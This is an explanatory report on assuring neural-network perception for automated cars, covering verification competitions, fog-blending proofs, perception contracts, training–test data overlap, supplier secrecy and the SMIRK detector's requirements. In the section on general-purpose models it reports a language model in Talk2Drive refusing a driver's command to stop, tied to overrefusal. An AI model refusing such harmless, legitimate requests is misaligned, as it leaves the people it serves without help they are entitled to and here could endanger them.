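The *x* terms cancel, so the program gets the exact upper limit without splitting anything. In a deep network, the terms rarely cancel completely, and the error tends to grow with each layer. The strongest programs therefore combine straight-line bounds with branch and bound.

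### How the cases multiply

A program only has to split a ReLU unit into two cases if the unit's input could be either negative or positive. If the input lies in [2, 5], the unit passes it on unchanged, and if it lies in [−5, −2], the output is zero. Once every unit is decided, that part of the problem contains only weighted sums and is easy to finish. With *k* undecided units, there can be up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> cases. Twenty undecided units can mean more than a million cases. The smallest of the steering networks described below has about ten times 515 units, and 515 undecided units could already give a number of cases with 156 digits.

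2<sup>*k*</sup> is the maximum number of cases, and a proof may need fewer. The small network above has two undecided units, which could mean four cases, but a single cut at zero decided both units because they are never active together. Good bounds can also settle many cases at once.

Nobody is likely to find a verification method that is fast for every network. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

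One set of test problems from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs, shows where the difficulty comes from. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the set in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem starts as a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The designer turns the puzzle into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose output reaches 1 for an allowed input only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

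NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many useful cases are much easier. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify ten properties of these networks, some checks took days and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case.

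Networks that classify images are harder to verify because they have far more inputs. Developers have to choose between complete verifiers, which keep splitting the problem until they have an answer, and incomplete ones, which are faster but sometimes fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built a complete verifier that checks similar images together. On networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, it cut the average time to verify a set of images from 13 hours to 5.

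### The 2026 verification competition

Eleven teams entered VNN-COMP in 2026, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organizers run every program on rented computers of equal cost. A program earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organizers then scale the results so that the best program on each set of problems gets 100.

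The main track in 2026 had 24 sets, so a perfect score was 2,400. α,β-CROWN, which also came first in 2025, won with 2,344. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck's developers had an AI coding tool write their program over two months.

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the 3,373 problems, but almost a third of these involve tiny networks that classify sentences. The results on image networks are more relevant to cars:

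| Problem set | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 (large photo classifier) | 18 | 100% | 18 | 0 |
| YOLO (small object detector) | 72 | 92% | 66 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (photo classifier) | 200 | 89% | 139 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 (photo classifier) | 200 | 80% | 127 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 80% | 0 | 36 |
| Certified training (photo classifiers) | 60 | 63% | 27 | 11 |
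| Vision transformers (photo classifiers) | 200 | 62% | 123 | 0 |

VGGNet-16 has 138 million weights, about eighteen times as many as SMIRK's detector, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGGNet-16 problem. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how much of the image can change as well as on the network's size, and some of the VGGNet-16 problems change only one pixel. In the traffic-sign set, by contrast, no program proved any of the 45 problems, and α,β-CROWN found a slightly altered image that broke the property in 36 of them. The most accurate of the three networks in that set had classified 96% of its German test signs correctly.

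The percentages for the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets understate how easy a random image would be to verify, because the designers removed the images that a basic method could already verify. The results list proofs by one program, ACT, for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. But the designers had also removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, which makes a false proof hard to catch, and ACT lost points for ten wrong answers on other sets.

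A problem may be unsettled because the program ran out of time, crashed or gave up. Ladner and colleagues report time-out rates for six networks whose developers had used certified training, a method that makes robustness easier to prove. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5%, and the rates for individual networks ranged from 1.3% to 14.3%.

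Certified training lowers accuracy. The networks that the developers trained for an ε of 8/255 classified only about 57% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for about 35%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of the same photographs correctly. A carmaker would have to decide whether a detector with more provable robustness is safer if it also misses more pedestrians.

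The verification programs can also contain bugs. The judges rejected 94 of NeuralSAT's answers and one of α,β-CROWN's. The organizers hope eventually to require each program to produce a proof that other software can check. Such proofs would be very important if a safety case depended on a program's answer.

### A detector for 52 by 52 pixels

The YOLO set is the closest in the main track to a car's pedestrian detector. It uses a modified version of YOLOv2, an older relative of the detector in SMIRK. To make verification easier, the designers replaced the backbone, which extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network. The modified detector divides a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels into a 13 by 13 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, each with a position, a confidence score and a class. The designers also trained the network on deliberately altered images to make it more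 robust.

The property holds if at least one box still reports the same object, with confidence above a set threshold, for every allowed change to the image. Within time limits averaging five minutes, α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of the 72 problems, and Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each proved it in 64. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that uses straight-line bounds without splitting, proved it in only 8, so splitting made a large difference.

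Carmakers don't publish enough about their detectors for a direct comparison, but even SMIRK's detector is much larger than the verified one. Its images have more than 130 times as many pixels. Shrinking a SMIRK image to a height of 52 pixels would reduce a pedestrian from 100 pixels tall to about 11. The proven property is also weaker than SMIRK's requirements, because it allows any number of false boxes. The property applies only to the network's raw output, so the proof doesn't cover any software that later sorts or discards boxes.

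A smaller track of the competition included a network from Collins Aerospace with 1.2 million input values, slightly more than a colour image of SMIRK's size would have. Five programs tried its six problems, and the only answers they found were counterexamples. The competition's results show that step 4 of the argument, that direct verification is unavailable, is false for small detectors and small changes, but they include no proof about a detector that takes images as large as SMIRK's.

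### Steering through fog that nobody drove in

Engineers can make verification much easier by letting only one quantity vary instead of thousands of pixels. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did this for networks that steer a car directly from camera images. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test a highway and an arterial road with tighter bends. The simulated car kept to 20 miles per hour, and the network controlled only the steering. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and another on a mixture of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks ranged from 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units.

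A simulator can produce the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, with the camera in exactly the same place. Ghalan and colleagues then blended the two images:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

At *s* = 0 the image is clear, at *s* = 1 it has the full fog, and between them it is a mixture of the two. They did the same for night and low sun. Bound propagation then gave a range for the steering angle over all values of *s* at once. To keep the range tight, they divided the values of *s* into 16 pieces and calculated bounds for each. With only four pieces, one result was 7% over the limit.

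The limit came from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side when the car is centred. If the steering is wrong by a constant angle Δδ for *T* seconds, the car drifts sideways by about

$$\frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

where *v* is the speed and *L* is the distance between the front and rear axles, here 3.005 metres. Ghalan and colleagues chose a *T* of 1.85 seconds because it matched the point at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway, and they kept the same value for the arterial road. With these numbers, a steady error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 metres. They compared this angle with the average steering deviation along the road, since a brief error that soon reverses hardly moves the car.

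On the arterial road, they calculated the average over 133 camera positions and let the strength of the fog vary between positions. Trying just ten strengths at each position would mean testing 10<sup>133</sup> combinations. The bound covers all of these and every strength between them, and computing it takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

Ghalan and colleagues also drove every network in every condition and compared the outcomes with the calculation. Excluding the clear condition, where the comparison is trivial, the two agreed in ten of twelve cases, including all six on the highway. In the other two, the mixed-trained network stayed in its lane on the arterial road, once in fog and once at night, although the calculation had not cleared it. They found particular patterns of fog and darkness, varying from position to position, that would push the average error to about 1.2 times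 the limit. No test drive could have produced these patterns, because CARLA applies each condition evenly along the road. Real fog is patchy, but only a very unlucky pattern would push the steering in the same direction at nearly every position.

For the clear-trained network on the arterial road, the calculated error exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun, but not at full strength. It reached 1.01 times the limit in fog at *s* = 0.41 and 1.87 times the limit in low sun at *s* = 0.60, compared with 0.69 in full fog and 0.37 in full low sun. A check only at full strength would have missed both violations.

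Ghalan and colleagues think this explains why the car left its lane on every attempted lap in both conditions. However, they drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit. The laps show that a calculation at full strength alone would have missed a real failure. They don't confirm that the car fails at the intermediate strengths, where nobody has driven it, and Ghalan and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

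The proof guarantees a range for the steering on a set of blended images, but whether the car stays in its lane also depends on the average and on the fitted 1.85 seconds. In low sun, the mixed-trained network passed the calculation on the arterial road, yet in the simulator it used up the entire 0.668 metres. One reason this can happen is that the calculation measures how much low sun changes the steering compared with clear conditions, and the network already strays from the centre of the lane in clear conditions.

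This is a small study of small networks in a simulator, with one camera and a constant low speed. It still answers a question that testing can't, because tests can cover only a finite number of fog strengths.

### Pixel distance and weather

Ghalan and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to using proofs for cars is describing the disturbance, not the mathematics. Night changes most pixels in an image by a large amount. An ε-ball big enough to contain the night version of a daytime image would also contain vast numbers of images that no camera could take. A network would fail on some of them, but those failures would not show how it behaves at night. A small ε avoids this problem but also excludes the effects of weather.

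Blended images are one way to address this, and VNN-COMP contains others. In one set of problems, an image generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier varies the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, so it checks only images that the generator could draw. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. Another set covers small movements of a camera inside a room. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 problems, but some of the movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

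All these methods need evidence that the mathematical set resembles the real disturbance, and visual similarity isn't enough. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog, which reproduced CARLA's foggy images fairly well, but they abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's. They report no similar comparison between their half-strength blends and fog that CARLA renders at half density. Comparing CARLA's fog with real fog would require measurements on a real road.

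### Access to the weights

Bound propagation needs the network's weights and architecture but not its training data, so an assessor can still use it when a supplier shares the finished network and keeps the data secret. An assessor who can only send images to the network and see its outputs can't use it.

SobolBox, another program in the 2026 competition, looks for faults without using the network's weights. It tries many inputs and searches near the ones with the most extreme outputs. This method found 42 of the 47 known counterexamples for the aircraft networks. But when SobolBox reports that a property holds, that means only that its search found no violation, and its developer says that such results are not proofs.

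Ghalan and colleagues reply that the developer always has the weights and can give them to an assessor. The developer could instead run the verifier and share only the result, but the assessor would then have to trust that the developer used the right network, the right property and a verifier without bugs. Proofs that other software can check would reduce the concern about bugs, but checking them would still require the network.

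### Perception contracts

A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. If *P* requires only that the output not change, a detector that never reports anyone satisfies it, as it does the one-pixel rule. Designers can avoid this by starting from images that the network gets right, as in the YOLO set. Even then, the proof does not cover ghost braking, or a person lying on the road if no test image shows one.

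Engineers can reply by starting from what the car needs and working back to the network. A perception contract does this by stating how wrong the perception component may be in each situation. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it with the help of a set *R* of safe states from which a suitable controller can always keep the car safe. For each true state *x*, the contract *M*(*x*) is a set of permitted perception outputs. It has to meet two conditions:

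- conformance: in every state in *R* and every environment considered, the real perception component's output lies in *M*(*x*)
- correctness: in every state in *R*, the car's next state is also in *R*, whichever output in *M*(*x*) the controller receives

For instance, a contract might require the reported distance to be between 36 and 44 metres when the car ahead is 40 metres away. Engineers would then prove that the braking software keeps the car safe for every report in that range. This property is worth proving because it concerns collisions rather than pixels. Engineers need to examine only the braking software and the physics of the car, not the network, so an assessor without access to the network's weights can also use the method.

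The difficulty is showing that the perception software conforms to the contract. Miao and colleagues explain that earlier work checked this only on data, because the software and its dependence on the environment are so complex. While the car is driving, their own method uses the contract in reverse to estimate which true states could have led to the reported distance, and the controller then acts on the most dangerous of them. They trained another network on examples to make this estimate, so it can be wrong as well.

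Miao and colleagues tested the method on simulated cruise control in different weather, with networks that estimated the distance to the car ahead and the position in the lane. The original system had become unsafe in 45 scenarios. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73%) and made the trips only 2.8% longer on average. Because all 45 were known failures, the 73% measures how often the correction prevented a known failure, not how safe the system would be in traffic. The researchers attribute the other 12 to violations of conformance, where the true state was not among those the method allowed for. The proof about the controller doesn't help in such cases, and finding out how often they occur requires comparing the network's estimates with the true values in labelled data.

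## What do closed training data and supplier pipelines hide from an assessor?

A verification program can analyze a network's weights without seeing any training images. Step 3 of the argument concerns the other route to direct verification, which is to examine the images, labels and training runs that produced the network. The premise is that assessors have no access to these. That is often true for networks in production cars, although SMIRK's developers published everything. Some of this information is unavailable because companies keep it secret, and some because nobody wrote it down.

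### What an assessor would want to know

Suppose an assessor has to judge a pedestrian detector that a carmaker bought from a supplier. Six things about its training would help.

| What to ask about | Why it bears on robustness | Who is most likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions covered | A detector that trained on few night images is more likely to miss people at night | Data collector, supplier |
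| Labelling rules and error rates | If annotators left out people on scooters, the detector may have learned to leave them out too | Annotation company |
| Overlap between training and test images | A good test score may partly reflect memory | Whoever divided the images |
| Synthetic images | The network may rely on details that only the simulator produces | Supplier |
| Pre-trained parts | The network may have gaps from images that the supplier never saw | Developer of the original network |
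| Changes between releases | Test results for one version may not hold for the next | Supplier |

A measured miss rate is harder to trust if the training and test images overlap, because the test is then too easy. The miss rate also depends on the labelling rules, which determine which misses count. If the rules for the test images exclude people on scooters, a detector isn't penalized for missing them, and any it does detect count as false positives.

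### Frames from the same drive

Developers test a detector on images that they kept out of training. When the images are video frames, keeping out single frames isn't enough. nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, consists of 1,000 drives of about 20 seconds, each with about 40 labelled frames. As *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out, the frames of one drive share the same objects, weather and road. If a developer randomly puts 70% of all frames in the training set and the rest in the test set, a typical test frame has a 91% chance of having at least one neighbour, half a second away, in the training set. The detector can then score well by recognizing pedestrians that also appear in its training images.

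Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured how much overlap between training and test images can inflate a detector's score. They used Cirrus, a public dataset of 6,285 images in seven sequences from different places. They trained the YOLOv7 detector on five sequences and tested it on the other two, where it found 47% of the objects. Then they copied 10% of the test images into the training set, removed the same number of other images, and trained again, so the only new roads the detector saw were ones from the test. Over ten repeats with different random choices, it found 56% of the objects on average. Mean average precision, an overall score between 0 and 1, rose from 0.486 to 0.595.

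The copied images alone probably can't explain the gain. If the detector had found every object in them and done no better on the rest, it would have found about 52% of all objects, assuming objects are spread evenly over the images. It seems to have improved on the other test images too, since they came from the same two sequences.

The same researchers then put the first 5,231 labelled images of KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, in a training set and the remaining 2,250 in a test set. This would be safer than a random division if KITTI's numbering kept images from the same drive together, but it doesn't. One training image looked almost identical to a test image about 4,000 places later. In 851 pairs of a training and a test image, both images had the same perceptual hash, a short code that comes out similar for pictures that look similar. These findings concern the researchers' own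 division of KITTI, not its official test images, whose labels are not public.

Keeping whole drives together avoids this problem, but cars also return to the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) looks at networks that draw a map of the road from the car's sensors. In nuScenes, about 80% of the validation images were taken within five metres of a training image. The best camera-only network scored 72.7 out of 100 on the original division and 26.2 when the researchers trained and tested it in separate areas. On the original division, another network drew a side road that was not visible in any of its images.

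The effect on a pedestrian detector should be smaller, because pedestrians, unlike buildings, move. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* accepts nuScenes' original split as fair for detecting moving objects. Some datasets avoid the question. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that in Cityscapes, for example, each city belongs to only one set.

Overlap causes more trouble for an assessor than for a developer. The mapping networks ranked in nearly the same order on both divisions, so a developer who only wanted the best network would have chosen well with either. An assessor has to compare a score with a fixed limit, and a score of 72.7 would have been badly misleading about the network's performance on streets it had never seen.

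### Who knows about the data

One company may record the driving data, another label it, and a third train the network and sell it to the carmaker, perhaps as part of a camera or a chip. A regulator or test house then depends heavily on what the carmaker can find out from these suppliers.

For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people in seven group sessions, drawn from three international carmakers, one supplier and one annotation company, all active in Sweden. They then discussed the results in a workshop with 25 people from the industry, five of whom they had already interviewed. One safety engineer explained that a carmaker normally can't see the details of a supplier's development outside occasional joint reviews on site, because those details are intellectual property. When the workshop voted on business problems, transparency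 came second with 20% of the 46 votes, behind tools with 22%.

However, access wouldn't have answered all of the carmakers' questions. They pressed their suppliers for better measures of data quality, and one supplier admitted that it had trouble coming up with them. Someone at the annotation company asked how to tell whether a dataset contains a wide enough variety of children, as well as enough of them. Nobody had a good answer, so the supplier had no such figure to disclose.

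The participants also worried more about inconsistent labels than about boxes that were a few pixels off. With hundreds of people labelling images, the same type of object could get one class in one image and a different class in the next. An assessor who looked at a few dozen neat boxes might not notice the inconsistency.

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at labelling. It draws on more than 50 hours of interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, and sorts the problems into 18 types. In one project, the list of object types came from the United States and didn't include trams. In another, nobody had decided whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. Some annotators simply approved labels that a program had suggested.

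A carmaker's requirements could become incomplete or altered as they passed from one organization to another, and annotators often didn't know what the labels were for. One perception expert at an annotation company thought annotators should not have to read 140 pages of instructions.

*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on the same interviews and covers the labelling rules. Under time pressure, one team cut its manual checks from 10% to 5%. Other teams skipped unusual cases to meet their quotas, although these are often the cases an assessor would most want to see. A third group changed its rules during a project and later couldn't tell which version of the labels had caused which fault.

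These studies show what can go wrong but not how often. Saeeda and colleagues kept only problems that came up more than three times, and they didn't measure the error rate of any dataset. Both samples are small and European, and neither included a regulator or a test house.

A carmaker's own test engineers may also know little about the data. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), Babu, Pandey and colleagues asked ten practitioners at one carmaker about overlap between training and test images. All six who built networks or handled data had encountered it. One had pooled images from several vehicles and split them randomly, 70% for training and 30% for validation. The two system designers and two verification engineers had not come across a case in their work.

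The industry cases came to light in pilot projects, well before production. This is mildly reassuring, but people can only report the overlap they noticed. Some found it because a score seemed implausibly high, and a slightly inflated score might not raise suspicion.

### Why companies keep data closed

Companies have good commercial reasons for secrecy. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) asked people at autonomous-driving companies why they don't share safety-critical data. They feared the data would reveal how their company defines safety, how it builds its machine-learning systems and where its vehicles are most likely to fail. Even where and when a company records can show a competitor which situations it considers dangerous.

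Liability gives companies reason both to hide data and to demand it. Participants in the same study thought shared data might show where responsibility for safety could pass from one party to another. Yet a carmaker told Heyn and colleagues that it needed to know what data its supplier had used, because in court it would have to prove it had not just believed the supplier's assurances.

Privacy law also limits access to the data, since street recordings show faces and number plates. Saeeda and colleagues found that companies unsure what the law allows may leave out sensitive images, which makes the dataset less representative. An assessor would then see a gap but might not learn the reason for it.

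Contracts often don't help. One supplier in the study by Heyn and colleagues said customers usually give it very abstract requirements, such as never missing a pedestrian. Such a contract specifies an impossible result and may give the carmaker no right to see the training images. Some carmakers have responded by looking for partners who will share more of their work, even if those partners aren't the cheapest.

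Secrecy also affects research on the subject. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), based on interviews with the same 19 people, leaves out the raw interviews and details of how the companies work because this information is sensitive.

### Secrecy, missing records and unintelligibility

A supplier that withholds a complete list of its training images could solve the problem by sharing it, but an assessor can't be given labelling rules that a team agreed in meetings and never wrote down. An engineer in the study by Saeeda and colleagues described information of this kind as temporary and easily forgotten. The assessor could try to infer the rules from the finished labels, but the only reliable remedy is to keep records from the start.

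Opacity of structure is different because it also affects the supplier's own engineers. They may have every training image and every weight and still be unable to tell why the detector missed a particular cyclist. Full access would let an assessor know as much as the engineers do, which is an improvement, but it wouldn't make the network readable.

Disclosing a system doesn't necessarily make it understandable. SMIRK is fully public, but its network still can't be understood by reading it. By contrast, if a supplier used a simple decision tree and kept it secret, an assessor could understand it within minutes of getting access.

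### What full access would buy

If the supplier handed over everything, including the images, labels, training program and random seeds, the assessor could run the training again and confirm that it produces the same network. But nobody can yet work out from the training images what a network will do in a scene that is not among them.

An assessor can't determine how a network will behave from a list of its training images, because a second training run on the same images can produce a different network, and the two may disagree about a new image. Adding the random seeds and other training settings determines the network, but the assessor still has only a file of weights to examine. Kuwajima and colleagues also point out that deep networks can easily learn a training set whose labels are random. A network can therefore fit its training images without learning anything that helps with new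 ones.

This changes the role of step 3 in the argument. Step 1 relies on the assumption that known training data would make direct verification possible. If even complete data don't allow an assessor to derive behaviour on untested inputs, direct verification is impossible whether or not the data are secret. Secrecy is a bigger problem for the alternative, measuring detection accuracy, because an assessor who can't see the training images can't check whether a supplier's test images overlap with them.

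An assessor can largely avoid overlap between training and test data by recording new test drives after training has finished, on roads the supplier never used. This takes time and money, and the supplier would still have to disclose where it recorded its training data, though a list of places reveals much less than the images do.

Access to the training data also helps an assessor decide what to test. If the data contain no wheelchairs, the detector might still recognize people who use them, but this should be among the first things tested. Kuwajima and colleagues mention CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of 1,469 computer vision hazards, as a possible basis for checking the coverage of test data. An assessor could also compare the training data with it, but this would reveal only missing conditions that the catalogue lists.

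### Documentation, audits and open releases

Good documentation is the easiest form of access to give an assessor. A datasheet records how a dataset was collected, its purpose and its known limitations, and a model card does something similar for a trained network. Babu and colleagues note that companies have adopted these practices unevenly. Some teams keep careful logs of experiments but poor records of where their data came from.

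A datasheet can contain only what its writer knew. The people who divided KITTI by image number could honestly have written that no image appeared in both sets, because finding the 851 matching pairs required comparing the images. The experts whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed recommended linking each batch of labels to the version of the rules that its annotators had followed, which would let an assessor find every image labelled before a rule changed.

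Under a confidentiality agreement, a third-party assessor could examine the data at the supplier's offices, choose a random sample for independent relabelling, and publish only the results. This would produce the label error rate that the interview studies lack, while protecting most trade secrets. The supplier would have to trust the assessor, and the assessor would have to check that the supplier had shown the complete dataset.

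Some checks need even less access. The supplier could compute perceptual hashes of its training images and let the assessor compare them with hashes of the test images. This should catch neighbouring frames from one drive, but would probably miss two visits to the same street from different directions, so the assessor would also need the recording locations. One engineer told Babu and colleagues that such repeat visits had happened in practice.

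Open release lets anyone do these checks. Outsiders found the overlap in nuScenes because the images and their locations were public. More recently, Nvidia has released the weights of Alpamayo-R1, the driving model that generates explanations of its actions, and has separately published more than 1,700 hours of driving recordings. With the weights, outsiders can run the model on their own scenes or try to prove properties of it, but to check for overlap they would also need to know exactly which recordings it was trained on. Neither release reveals anything about the data used to train a different network in a production car.

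### General-purpose models in vehicles

Carmakers have begun to consider language models and other general-purpose models for driving tasks. A carmaker can negotiate with a supplier that builds a pedestrian detector for it, but it has much less influence over a company that trained a model on a large part of the web for millions of other customers.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) divides assurance into upstream and downstream parts. Upstream assurance concerns the model's general behaviour, which depends on data and training decisions that the carmaker doesn't control. Downstream assurance concerns what the model does in a particular vehicle. Established practice for machine learning in safety-critical products calls for an unbroken record from data collection to testing, but here the carmaker has only the last part of that record.

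Feakins and colleagues tested four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source research system that transcribes a driver's spoken request and uses a language model to convert it into a short program that controls the car. They gave each model the same 30 spoken commands for highways, intersections and parking. One model refused when the driver told the car to stop. Some models also took many seconds to answer, which is far too slow for steering. The researchers ran the test to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how common they are.

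The refusal is an example of an upstream problem that appears downstream. Feakins and colleagues connect it with overrefusal, the tendency of some models to refuse harmless requests. A carmaker could search all its own driving data and find nothing that explains such behaviour.

Further training by the carmaker doesn't remove this uncertainty. Feakins and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which additional training on seemingly harmless data had unintended effects on a model's behaviour. The carmaker would know which examples it had added, but not how they would interact with what the model had already learned.

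Closed training data also makes it harder to rule out overlap between training and test images. If a model was trained on images from the web, those images may include public driving datasets that a carmaker would use to test it. Without a list of the original training data, the carmaker can't safely rely on any test image that was public before the model was trained, so it has to record its own.

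## How does a safety requirement become a number a detector can be tested against?

Engineers can write safety requirements as limits on detection performance. SMIRK's developers did this for their pedestrian detector and published every stage of the work, so anyone can check how each limit relates to the harm it should prevent.

### From two hazards to six limits

At a workshop on how SMIRK could hurt someone, its developers identified two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking. To prevent missed pedestrians, they required the system to identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under four seconds. They also required it to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data, to prevent ghost braking.

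Neither requirement says how often the detector may be wrong, so the developers added six limits:

- accuracy of at least 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres
- a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres
- at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed in more than 20% of the images
- a position error of at most 50 centimetres within 80 metres
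- a speed of at least ten images per second

They also wrote four robustness requirements without numbers, covering the range of situations in the ODD and the pose, size and appearance of pedestrians. Reviewers added the ones on size and appearance during a formal inspection of the first draft.

Some of the numbers have a clear physical meaning. At 70 km/h, the four-second trigger corresponds to 78 metres, so a limit at 80 metres covers every distance at which a stationary pedestrian can trigger the detector. The camera takes ten images per second, so the car travels about 2 metres during one missed image and 9.7 metres during five in a row.

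Those 9.7 metres matter more when the pedestrian is close. Suppose the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a plausible figure for dry asphalt. The car then needs 27 metres to stop from 70 km/h. If it brakes 9.7 metres late, it still stops in time for a pedestrian 78 metres away, but it hits one 27 metres away at about 42 km/h. The separate miss limit within 50 metres is the only one of the six that distinguishes close pedestrians from distant ones.

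### The images behind the scores

A limit of 7% means little until someone specifies the test images. SMIRK's developers wrote 20 data requirements, grouped under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, every image must show a road from the camera's position on the car, the set must include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and no labelled box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

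A simulator makes such requirements easy to meet. The developers scripted 616 scenarios in which a figure crosses the road or moves along it, varying the speed, angle and starting point. They ran each one with eight different figures, for a total of 4,928, and added 100 scenarios in which a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road. Each pedestrian scenario contains only one pedestrian, but AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* describes an extension with 104 sequences in which several people cross.

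They then divided the images by figure, using three figures for training and tuning, two for the developers' own tests, and three for the independent test. This is stricter than keeping all the images from a drive in the same set, because the detector never sees a test figure during training.

The mix of pedestrian figures also affects the score, because an average miss rate weights each group by its share of the test set. The developers compared their mix with Swedish accident records. The child figure makes up 12.5% of SMIRK's pedestrians, while people under 20 account for 27% of the accidents and 12% of the deadly ones. Men account for 57% of the deadly accidents but 50% of the figures, because the developers raised the share of women to avoid a bias. Someone who cared about injuries as well as deaths could reasonably have included twice as many children.

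Images without pedestrians are harder to specify. On a real road, a camera records signs, bushes, dogs and letterboxes that a detector could mistake for a person. A simulated scene contains only what a script puts there, so SMIRK's detector encountered few such objects. Borg and colleagues say that how to write requirements for images without pedestrians is an open question.

### How SMIRK scored

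The independent test gave these results:

| | Limit | Detector alone | Detector plus image check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds, so SMIRK easily met the limits on position and speed.

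The accuracy figures understate detection performance. Borg and colleagues divide by all images, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%.

On its own, the detector fails the false-positive limit. The developers had set its confidence threshold to give a rate of 0.1% on their tuning images, but the rate was 0.42% on their own test images and 0.21% on the independent ones. The tuning images contained no shapes other than cylinders, and the detector later mistook cones and pyramids for people.

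This rate also depends on the mix of images. About 300 of the detector's 330 false positives came from the 5,880 images without a pedestrian, so it drew a false box in roughly 5% of those. The overall rate is low because 96% of the images contain a pedestrian. If only half did, the same detector's rate would be about 2.6%, or 26 times the limit.

The full system fails only the limit on sequences, at least as the developers wrote that limit. The requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, and SMIRK with the image check had more than one miss in 2.3%. In their results, however, Borg and colleagues compare this figure with a limit of 3% and count the requirement as met. The detector alone passes under either limit.

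### The road worker and the child

Averages can hide a group that the detector handles badly, so the independent testers also reported results separately by distance, speed, sex and age, and for pedestrians cut off by the edge of the image. The rates below are misses as a share of all images with a pedestrian in that group, at any distance.

| | Pedestrian images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with image check |
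|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 67,569 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Men | 67,609 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Children | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Cut off by the image edge | 1,031 | 16% | 22% |

The difference between men and women probably has little to do with sex. The test set contained only one man, the road worker, and one woman, who wore business clothes. The image check rejects pictures that don't resemble the training images, and no road worker appeared in the training images. Of the 2,762 correct detections it rejected, 2,546 (92%) showed the road worker.

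All 2,762 of these pedestrians were within 50 metres, where the limit for misses is 7%. The published counts don't include a miss rate for the road worker at that distance, but they allow an estimate. If the two adults appeared equally often within 50 metres, as the identical scripts suggest, SMIRK missed the road worker in about 9% of the images. The average miss rate of 3.2% meets the limit because SMIRK missed the woman and the child less often. One requirement is to identify pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but it is hard to see how a 9% miss rate satisfies this one. In the simulated drives, SMIRK did brake for the road worker all four times he appeared.

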